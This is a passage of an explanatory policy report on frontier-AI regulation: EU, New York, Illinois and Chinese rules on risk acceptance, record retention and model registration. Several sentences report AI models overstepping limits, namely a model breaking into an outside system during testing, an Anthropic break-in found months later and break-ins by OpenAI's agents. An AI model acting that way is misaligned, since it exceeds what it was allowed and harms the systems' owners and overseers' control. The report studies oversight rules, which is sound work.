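The Code's rules on acceptance, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a developer to explain and justify how it uses its risk tiers to decide what is acceptable. The developer must also judge the overall risk, since risks that are tolerable individually may be unacceptable together.

The safety margin must allow for the possibility that the model may become more capable after the assessment, that the tests may have underestimated it, and that people may get around the safeguards. A developer can set the margin by checking how far its tests underestimated earlier models.

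When the risk is unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before going any further. Where necessary, the developer must also withhold the model, restrict access to it or recall it. The same rule applies to continued development and to the developer's own use of the model.

The European Commission does not say how much risk is acceptable. The Code's acceptance rules do not mention a model's benefits, although a developer could consider them when choosing its criteria. Developers must state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model, but they do not have to give outsiders any influence.

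### New York's deleted ban

New York's original bill took the final judgement away from the developer by banning large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". An early version from the New York State Senate defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes that a model committed with limited human intervention. The developer was responsible for harm that a person inflicted only if it had made that harm substantially easier or more likely. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

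The bill did not define "unreasonable". Courts use the word in negligence cases, where they commonly weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. A court might therefore have allowed a very useful model with a small risk that nobody could remove. Developers did not need approval before release, but the attorney general could have sought fines or a court order. The drawback was that developers could not know beforehand which risks a court would find unreasonable.

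The ban was still in the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after using New York's chapter amendment process. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as agreeing to sign bills rather than veto them, in return for changes. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one without the ban. It also cut the maximum fines tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

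Under the new article, the limits on what a large developer may release come mainly from its own framework. If Larkfield promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain tier, releasing one would break the law. New York's law does not impose that limit itself if Larkfield makes no such promise. California and Illinois take the same approach.

### How medical-device law handles the same problem

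An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, but it sometimes shocks patients needlessly, and the surgery to implant it can cause infections. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must first reduce such risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. The manufacturer must judge the remaining risk acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients, and must tell users about that risk. An independent body checks the evidence before an implant like this goes on sale.

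Suppose an implant prevents 60 deaths among 1,000 people with serious heart disease and causes five through complications. Among 1,000 healthy people, it might prevent one death and still cause five. The residual risk is the same in both groups, but only the first group should have the implant. The manufacturer can make this comparison because it has stated which patients the implant is for.

Larkfield can't do the same for Heron because it doesn't know in advance how many customers will use the model to check invoices, design enzymes or plan an attack. A heart patient receives both the benefit and the risk and can refuse the operation, but the victims of a biological attack never agreed to the risk. Warnings are also less useful for Heron. They help a surgeon use the device safely, but a detailed account of Heron's remaining weaknesses could help an attacker.

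Under device law, a warning cannot make up for a failure to design out a danger or make an unacceptable device acceptable, and in this respect the law is still a useful model. The AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk systems to judge residual risk acceptable, but it has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models. For those models, the test appears only in the voluntary Code.

### What developers did when they could not rule out a danger

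Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, unless the company had established that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It released the model with those protections before determining whether it needed them.

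The protections included filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not intend the filters to stop the model from giving out single, commonly available facts. It acknowledged that they might block some legitimate questions and that people would find new ways round them. The company also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, because a thief needs time to copy a large set of weights.

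OpenAI made a similar choice with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for hacking ability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but treated it as if it did. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards included automated monitoring and a scheme that gave trusted users access to advanced abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a public post, where he called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, although the company's technical report left that question open.

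In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, so that they could use these abilities for defensive cybersecurity before attackers had them. Anthropic had held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting its own staff use an early version widely.

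Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview to be low overall, but the model got top scores on many of the company's most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and staff impressions. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed CB-1, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Limiting access made misuse by strangers less likely but did much less to reduce the risk that the model itself would misbehave, which Anthropic rated as very low but higher than for earlier models.

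For the successor, Anthropic used the two-product arrangement described earlier. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, selected partners received Claude Mythos 5 first, while the public could buy the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5. Splitting access this way lets a developer accept a risk for vetted users that it would not accept for everyone.

OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, in its model Astra, which was then unreleased. It made the announcement the day after reaching that conclusion. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

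These cases show that developers sometimes treat doubt as a reason for caution, but they are cases that developers chose to describe. A company that released a model despite similar doubts might not disclose those doubts, and one that abandoned a model might never mention it.

### Can a developer write its way to release?

A duty to document risk may reward developers more for describing risks well than for making models safer. Under the 2023 draft, a developer could have admitted that its model posed a grave danger, explained why the danger could not be removed, and released the model the same day. The Code calls for a justification, but the company that wants to sell the model also writes the test and can revise it.

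Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Earlier versions tied each threshold to a set of protections. The new version still requires the company to address the thresholds, but gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. That assessment can include evidence that a threshold misses, but outsiders will find it harder to show that the company has broken its own rule.

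Yet Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos Preview, and it states in a footnote that this policy did not require it to do so. A competitor with the same policy and test results could have sold such a model to everyone. The footnote does not establish what the Code required, because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. A signatory with a model like this would have to explain to the AI Office why the cyber risk of a general release was acceptable.

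The usual reply is that a written admission creates evidence. In the EU, if a condition that a developer listed in its Model Report occurs, the AI Office can hold the developer to its own reasoning. Listed conditions are more useful than a bare admission because they give the regulator a specific claim to check.

In New York, the evidence would matter mostly in lawsuits under other laws. The amended act, as printed by the New York State Senate, gives individuals no right to sue for violations, but it leaves duties under other laws intact. Suppose Heron causes the bank run described earlier, and Larkfield had warned of this in its published report. A bank suing for negligence could use the report to show that Larkfield foresaw the harm. It would still have to prove that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care, and Larkfield could cite the same report to show that it tested carefully. The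 act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Berman and Oberfield think the governor's changes reduced the threat of liability, because companies reporting an incident can hedge about what was within their control.

This kind of evidence is also most useful after the harm has happened. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the act, and no court award can reverse mass deaths. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, so the record may also be unreliable. The threat of a lawsuit may deter carelessness, but it may also lead careful companies to write less down.

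A bill introduced in May 2026 would give New York some say over the criteria. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require a state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Developers would still decide whether to release a model, but they could no longer rely on a framework that fell below those standards.

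## What must developers write down, and how long must they keep it?

A developer that releases a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare a technical file for the authorities, a shorter set of information for downstream providers and a public summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also record how it tested the model. Signatories to the Code of Practice keep most of these records for ten years after release, but the AI Act sets a fixed period only for the EU representatives of foreign developers. California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep the originals of redacted documents for five years, and Illinois requires them to keep audit reports longer.

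### The technical file for authorities

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical file. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, how it trained the model, and why it made the main design choices. It must also record where the data came from, how it filtered the data and looked for bias, and how much computation and energy it used. *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* requires the developer to keep this file up to date and hand it over on request, but not to send it to anyone at release.

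Signatories can write the file by completing the Model Documentation Form in the Code's transparency chapter. Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, mark each entry for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or some combination of them, and they often give these readers different levels of precision. Take the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation. Suppose its developer trained it for 70 days on 16,000 chips, each drawing a kilowatt with its share of the cooling. Some of its entries would look like this:

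| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 4.1 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Size of training data | 1.6 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Not included |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | Not included |
| Training time | 70 days; 1.1 million chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Not included |
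| Energy used in training | 2.7 × 10^4 megawatt-hours | 2.7 × 10^4 megawatt-hours | Not included |
| Sources of data | Web crawling, public datasets, user data | Same | Same |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Short description | Short description | Not included |

Oliver and Bommasani recommend brief written entries: 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on how and why the developer made its key design choices. In 200 words, a developer can say that it filtered medical records out of the training data, but can hardly show how well the filter worked.

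The form also has no entry for evaluation results, even though Article 53 requires the technical file to include them. Signatories record these results elsewhere for models with systemic risk. For other models, a developer could complete the form and still leave out results the Act requires.

### What downstream providers receive

A downstream provider needs to know how to connect a model to its product and what the model can and cannot do. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, the developer must tell the provider which tasks and kinds of system the model is meant for, what the usage policy allows, which software the model works with and how much input it can take. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it prepared them.

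Signatories give downstream providers this information without waiting for a request. If a downstream provider needs more to understand the model or to meet its own legal duties, a signatory must normally answer within 14 days, but may protect its trade secrets.

If these rules had applied to the model in FoloToy's teddy bear, OpenAI could have used the form to say that the model should not go into children's toys. FoloToy would not have received any test results automatically. The form also has no entry for how a model behaves in long conversations with children, so although FoloToy could have asked about this, it would have had to think of the question itself.

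### The public summary of training data

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data by the time it releases the model in the EU. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

- **Public datasets:** the developer names each large one, meaning any that supplies more than 3% of the public-dataset material of one type, such as text or images.
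- **Scraped websites:** the developer names its crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Licensed data:** the developer says only whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and what type of content they cover.
- **Other private datasets:** the developer names the main ones if their use is already public and otherwise describes them in general terms.
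- **User data:** the developer says whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products.
- **Synthetic data:** the developer names any model on the market that generated training data for it.

The developer does not have to reveal the proportions in which it mixed these sources. It reports the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". The 405-billion-parameter model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would be in that range.

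These limits make the summary less useful to some of the people it is meant to help. If a large developer scraped two million domains, it would list 200,000 of them, and a small blog would probably not be on the list. The European Commission recommends that developers tell owners of such sites, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain, but developers do not have to.

Summaries have often contained less than the template requires. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported in August that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used. Editions contain different pages, so a rightsholder could not check whether a particular work was included.

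Smaller developers have shown that fuller answers are possible. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of grades, gives one summary from the French developer Pleias an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the grading method. A low grade is not a legal finding that a developer broke the rules. Pleias may also have less to lose than OpenAI by describing its data.

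A developer that keeps training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Each new version should link to the earlier ones. The Commission's notice sets no date after which a developer may take a summary down.

### The extra file for models with systemic risk

For models with systemic risk, Section 2 of Annex XI also requires the technical file to describe the developer's evaluations, including their criteria, measures and results, and how the developer looked for the model's limitations. The file must also describe any adversarial testing and any changes made through fine-tuning. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (European Commission, 2025), adds a detailed description of the safeguards. This file is separate from the Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office at release.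 The developer keeps the file and supplies it on request.

Signatories must also keep track of their main decisions about systemic risk and why they chose particular methods. They do not have to collect this material in one place until the AI Office asks for it. The safety chapter's ten-year rule appears before this requirement and seems to cover only the descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. A signatory could therefore argue that no fixed period applies to the record of why it accepted a risk. The Parliament's 2023 draft had a similar gap, because its ten-year rule did not clearly cover the record of non-mitigable risks.

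Developers must keep separate records of serious incidents. For each incident, the developer records what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the developer responded. The developer must also analyse the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguard that failed.

### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep their technical documentation up to date but sets no end date for this duty. Article 54 requires the EU representatives of foreign developers to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. This copy includes the evaluation results if the model has systemic risk. *Article 22 Authorised representatives of providers of high-risk AI systems* sets the same period for the representatives of foreign companies that make high-risk systems.

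A representative must resign if it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why. Article 54 does not specify what then happens to the representative's copy of the file, which could matter most when the developer is suspected of breaking the Act.

The Code requires signatories themselves to keep documentation for ten years, wherever they are based. The transparency chapter counts the ten years for earlier versions of the documentation from the model's release, so a developer that replaced a version nine years after release would have to keep the old one for only one more year.

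Updating a model does not restart the period either, because the Commission treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). A developer that updated a model for 12 years could therefore destroy the early documentation while customers were still using it.

The safety chapter also requires developers to keep its extra file for at least ten years after release. They must keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

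When a developer removes information from a document before publishing it, the state laws require the developer to keep that information for five years. They do not require developers to keep a general file on each model. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly do not say when the five years begin, but the date of publication is the most natural starting point.

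Illinois has a separate rule for the yearly audits that begin in 2028. A large frontier developer must keep the full audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years".

### When could a developer destroy its records?

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional American company from earlier sections, releases another frontier model, Egret, on 1 February 2027 and withdraws it on 1 February 2030. Larkfield has signed the Code. These are the earliest dates on which it could destroy each record under the rules above:

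| Record | Source of the rule | Period | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU representative's copy of the technical file | AI Act | 10 years from release | 1 February 2037 |
| Earlier versions of the model documentation | Code | Until 10 years after release | 1 February 2037 |
| Descriptions of evaluations and safeguards | Code | At least 10 years from release | 1 February 2037 |
| Final report, dated 1 October 2029, on an incident that June | Code | At least 5 years from the later date | 1 October 2034 |
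| Information removed from the transparency report published at release | State laws | 5 years, probably from publication | 1 February 2032 |
| Full audit reports | Illinois law | Deployment plus 5 years | 1 February 2035, or later |
| Record of decisions about risk | Code | None clearly stated | No fixed date |
| Public summary of training data | AI Act | None stated | No fixed date |

Withdrawing Egret affects only the Illinois date. Even that date is uncertain, because each audit covers the whole company's compliance and the legislature wrote "a frontier model", not "the frontier model". If Larkfield were still selling its other model, Heron, in 2030, the state could argue that the five-year period had not begun.

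Open-weight models raise another difficulty because nobody can recall them. Illinois defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer may stop deploying a model long before people stop using it.

An EU-based developer that had not signed the Code would still need an up-to-date technical file while it offered the model, but its duty after withdrawing the model is unclear. A lawsuit or investigation may require any developer to keep records for longer.

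### Why keep records for so long?

Some harms take years to notice. Suppose a lender uses Egret from 2028 to summarise loan applications, and in 2034 a researcher compares several thousand summaries and finds that they make applicants with foreign names sound less reliable. Larkfield withdrew the model in 2030, and the people who trained it may have left. An investigator could still read in the technical file how Larkfield looked for bias in the training data, but the information Larkfield removed from its published report might have been gone since 2032.

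Lawsuits can also come late. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, generally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after a product's release, so the technical file should last about as long as most possible claims. But the directive allows up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear, and by then a developer could have destroyed the file. Destroying records early can also hurt the developer, which may need them to defend itself.

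Signatories to the Code also agree to start tracking relevant information before an incident occurs. The reason, according to the recitals to the Code's safety chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), is that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it.

### What the paper records leave out

None of these retention rules requires a developer to keep the model itself. In the lending case, an investigator would want to run Egret on the old applications with only the names changed and see whether the summaries differed. The technical file cannot replace that experiment, which would be impossible if Larkfield had deleted the weights after withdrawing Egret.

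The Documentation Form includes an entry for evidence of a model's identity. If people can download the model, the developer may give a hash, a short code that is calculated from the model file and changes if the file does. An investigator could use the hash to check whether a surviving copy was genuine, but not to rebuild a missing one. If the model is offered as a service, the developer may instead give the web address customers use to reach it. That address will probably stop working after the model is withdrawn.

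Storage costs do not explain this omission. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Protecting them from theft is harder. Besides the weights, an investigator would need working software and hardware, and the instructions and filters the lender had added.

Raw test transcripts are missing too. Signatories must describe their evaluations in detail and include at least five random samples from each in the Model Report, but neither rule requires them to keep every transcript. If a model broke into an outside system in one of 1,000 test runs, five random samples would have a 0.5% chance of including that run.

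Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 break-in until August, and it could correct its account because it still had the transcripts. A description written in January would not have mentioned the break-in, because nobody at the company knew about it. A developer that kept only what the Code clearly requires might have had nothing left to search.

### Trade secrets, security and personal data

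Developers have good reasons not to publish everything they record. For example, a competitor could save time and money by copying a successful mix of training data. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act deals with this by giving fewer people access to information that is more sensitive. The AI Office can see the exact training compute, but the public summary leaves it out.

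Authorities must keep the information they receive confidential. When the AI Office asks for entries from the form, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Article 78 of the EU AI Act also requires authorities to protect the information against cyberattacks and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The AI Office therefore cannot serve as a permanent archive. If an EU-based developer closed five years after releasing a model, the only complete copy of its file might be lost.

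Courts sometimes have to choose between protecting secrets and aiding an investigation. In a 2024 competition case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was suitable, necessary and appropriate, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). A court that applied the same test to a model's technical file might let an expert, but not a competitor, read it.

The states let developers remove trade secrets from published documents, along with information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Readers can then see that something is missing, but they usually can't judge whether the removal was justified.

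In Illinois, an auditor can see the full versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving the original. The state's access to the report is also subject to redactions. If the developer used all these powers, the full report in its own files might be the only lasting record of what the auditor found. If the state does obtain an unredacted audit report, that report is exempt from public-records requests.

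Trade secrecy is a better reason to restrict access to a file than to destroy it early. A training data mix that was valuable in 2027 will probably be worth little to competitors by 2037, but the record of it may still help explain a harm. Security risks can last longer. A detailed account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards could help attackers for as long as anyone runs the model, which could be indefinitely if it is open-weight. Developers can reduce this risk by encrypting these records and letting few people open them.

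Personal data is a stronger reason to delete records. If a talking toy gave a child dangerous advice, the conversation would be important evidence, but it might also contain the child's name, voice and family details. EU data-protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. The European Commission therefore made the five-year rule for incident records subject to other EU law, and allows developers to redact incident reports where that law requires it. A developer could often remove the child's name and the recording but keep the text of the exchange, which would still show what the model said and what prompted it.

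## What does registration involve, and what is it good for?

Registration is not by itself permission to release a model, but the names of registration schemes are a poor guide to how they work. In New York, a large developer may not legally operate a frontier model in the state without a routine-sounding "disclosure statement." Under China's "filing" process, officials test a service and can keep it offline until they are satisfied.

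### Four kinds of scheme

A developer that notifies an authority reports a fact and carries on with its work. Registration also creates an official record, and the authority usually publishes at least part of it. If a filing depends on a test, the authority accepts it only after the model or service passes. A licensing authority decides whether the developer may release the model, and can usually attach conditions or withdraw its permission later.

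| Scheme | Who acts | What goes on record | What the public sees | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (EU, for models with systemic risk) | The developer | The model, with evidence that it meets the condition | Only what the authority later publishes | No |
| Registration (New York) | The developer files, and a state office keeps the list | The company, its owners and its contacts | A list of developers that have filed | Only until the developer has filed and paid |
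| Filing that depends on a test (China) | The developer tests and files, then officials review and test again | Test results, test questions, blocked keywords, terms of service | Services that officials have accepted | Yes, until officials accept the filing |
| Licence (medicines, for example) | The developer applies, and the authority decides | The application, the evidence and the decision | Usually the licence and its conditions | Yes, until the authority grants it |

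A developer that fails the test for a Chinese filing can change its model and try again, whereas a licensing authority can permanently reject an application. This difference may not matter much to a company waiting to launch.

### The public database planned in 2023

Each entry in the database that the European Parliament planned for foundation models would have had eleven fields, and developers would have had to keep them up to date. Developers still have to record most of this information, but in several different documents, and the public sees much less of it:

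| Planned fields | Where the information is now |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details of the developer, of anyone filing on its behalf, and of its EU representative (three fields) | Documentation for the authorities |
| The model's trade name and any other identifier | Documentation for the authorities |
| Sources of training data | Public summary of training data |
| Abilities, limitations, foreseeable risks, safeguards, and the risks that remain, with reasons | Model Report to the AI Office, for models with systemic risk |
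| Computing power, training time and size | Technical file, which the AI Office can request |
| Performance, including on benchmarks | Technical file |
| Results of internal and external testing | Technical file, and the Model Report for models with systemic risk |
| EU countries where the model is available | No clear equivalent |
| Web address for further information (optional) | No clear equivalent |

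With a registry, a toymaker choosing a model could have looked up GPT-4o and its competitors in one place. Today it would have to collect the information from each developer, and most of the test results would be missing.

The entries might still have been hard to compare. The Parliament did not specify which benchmarks to use or how to describe the tests, so each developer could have chosen the results that suited it.

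### What developers tell the Commission today

A developer must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition, or of the day the developer learns that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the rule, the notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. If Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, settled its training plan for Heron on 20 August 2026, it had until 3 September to notify the Commission. It did so on 1 September and continued training.

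Larkfield does not need a reply from the Commission before it releases Heron six months later. If Larkfield had not notified the Commission, the Commission could have designated Heron as a model with systemic risk as soon as it found out about the model.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets, but the Act sets no deadline for publishing it. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify took effect. In September, after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, it would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

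The AI Office already has information it could put on a list, because developers have been sending it some since August 2025, as the European Commission confirms. Secrecy may explain part of the delay, because developers can notify the Office while a model is still being trained. If a list had named Heron in September 2026, Larkfield's competitors would have learned about an unannounced product. But secrecy does not justify leaving out models that are already on sale.

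### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even partly, without a current disclosure statement. The rule appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The developer files the statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it must include:

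- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- the names and details of a main contact, who receives inquiries from government bodies, and of two further contacts.

Private companies must disclose more about their owners than listed ones. If Larkfield is private, it must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it and everyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. An investment fund that sold a 6% stake in 2024 would appear in a statement filed in 2027. If Larkfield's shares trade on a stock exchange, it must name only owners of 50% or more, and there may be none. The legislature may have thought this enough because American securities law already requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

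None of the listed items describes a model. The office will learn where Larkfield's headquarters are, but not Heron's name, size or test results. Larkfield must publish some of these details in its transparency report anyway. The office can also ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". If it asks for the names of models and their release dates, the register of companies could become a register of models too.

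The duty covers development, so it can apply long before release. If some of Larkfield's engineers are working on Heron in New York on 1 January 2027, the company needs a statement that day. If it does all the work elsewhere, it doesn't need one until New York customers get access on 1 March. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information in the statement changes materially.

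Large frontier developers also pay the cost of administering the law in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify how to calculate them. If administration cost $5 million a year and ten developers were registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If the department instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, the largest companies would pay far more. With so few companies registered, adding or removing one would noticeably change what the others pay.

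A developer that files late or fails to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, and must also pay any share of the costs it owes. The office can impose this penalty on top of others under the law, but the daily amount alone will not worry a large developer. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in less than seven hours.

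The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the list will show who owns the developers.

Illinois has a similar rule. It bans developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of "the required fee", as quoted by DLA Piper. Developers file with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. California has no equivalent.

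Both states make it illegal to operate without a statement. New York's requirement differs from a licence because the section doesn't let the office reject a complete statement on the grounds that it considers a model dangerous. The section also sets no waiting period, so a developer could file a statement and release a model on the same day.

### How a service gets through China's filing system

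China's scheme covers far more companies and involves much more work. It is run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes the typical public chatbot or image generator. Companies file each service, so a model that supports different products may need more than one filing.

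Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together in 2024 from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The writer, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted and that the procedure kept changing. A typical filing goes roughly like this:

1. The developer enters its algorithm in an ordinary registry that dates from 2022. This is largely a formality.
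2. It tests the service against a national standard and writes a security self-assessment.
3. It sends the self-assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. It also gives officials accounts so that they can try the service.
4. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, test the service. If they are dissatisfied, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
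5. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
6. The provincial office announces the accepted service, and the central CAC later adds it to a national list.

Some of Bit Wise's interviewees said that the provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only pass on the documents. Practice may differ between provinces.

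China's registration process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. If Heron were a Chinese chatbot and Larkfield applied on 1 March 2027, the public could probably start using it between May and August. In New York, Larkfield could file its statement and release Heron on the same day.

Companies that build on a model its developer has already filed can take a shorter route. If their product calls the model directly, for example through an API, they register the product with the local office instead. A company selling a talking teddy bear in China would probably register this way. It would also have to display the model's name and filing or registration number prominently, or on the product's details page. With a label like this, American parents could have seen which model the Miko 3 robot was using.

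The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 products registered by the shorter route as of 31 October 2026. In August 2024 there were only 190 filed models. At the end of June 2026 there were 988 filed services and 598 registered products, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Over the next four months, filings rose by 26%, or about two a day, and registrations by the shorter route rose by 60%. Much of the growth is now in products built on other companies' models.

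The kinds of service on the list are also changing. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that the CAC's figures for July and August include seven services that run directly on phones. The figures for September and October include three more. The latest notice also counts one "human-like interactive" service, a label that presumably covers companion chatbots. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

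### What the Chinese standard tests

China's national standard for generative AI services took effect in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

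The developer prepares three sets of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each:

| Test | Questions in the set | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give safe answers? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
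| Does it answer what it should answer? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

With a sample of 1,000, a model can give 100 unsafe answers and still pass. This limit applies to the model's raw output, so it is stricter than the same limit applied after filtering. The provider must also screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other methods, and may suspend people who repeatedly enter prohibited material. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and is updated at least weekly.

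A bigger weakness is that the 90% is an average over all the risks. The first set needs at least 50 questions for each risk concerning core values or discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others. Suppose a developer writes 2,000 questions, of which 20 are about dangers to people's health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those 20. A model that answered all ten dangerously could still score 99%, so the test might not catch a fault like the teddy bear's advice on finding matches.

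The third set prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything awkward. A chatbot that refused every question about politics would do well on the second set but fail the third, which covers subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept. Outside politics, the third set is a useful safeguard against needless refusals. Neither the EU's Code nor the three American states have a similar pass mark.

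None of the three sets measures what a model could help an expert attacker achieve. An answer about making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or as otherwise prohibited content, but the standard has no equivalent of the human uplift studies or hacking exercises that developers run to assess catastrophic risk. A model could therefore pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. It could also fail because of how it treats history, even if it poses no physical danger to anyone.

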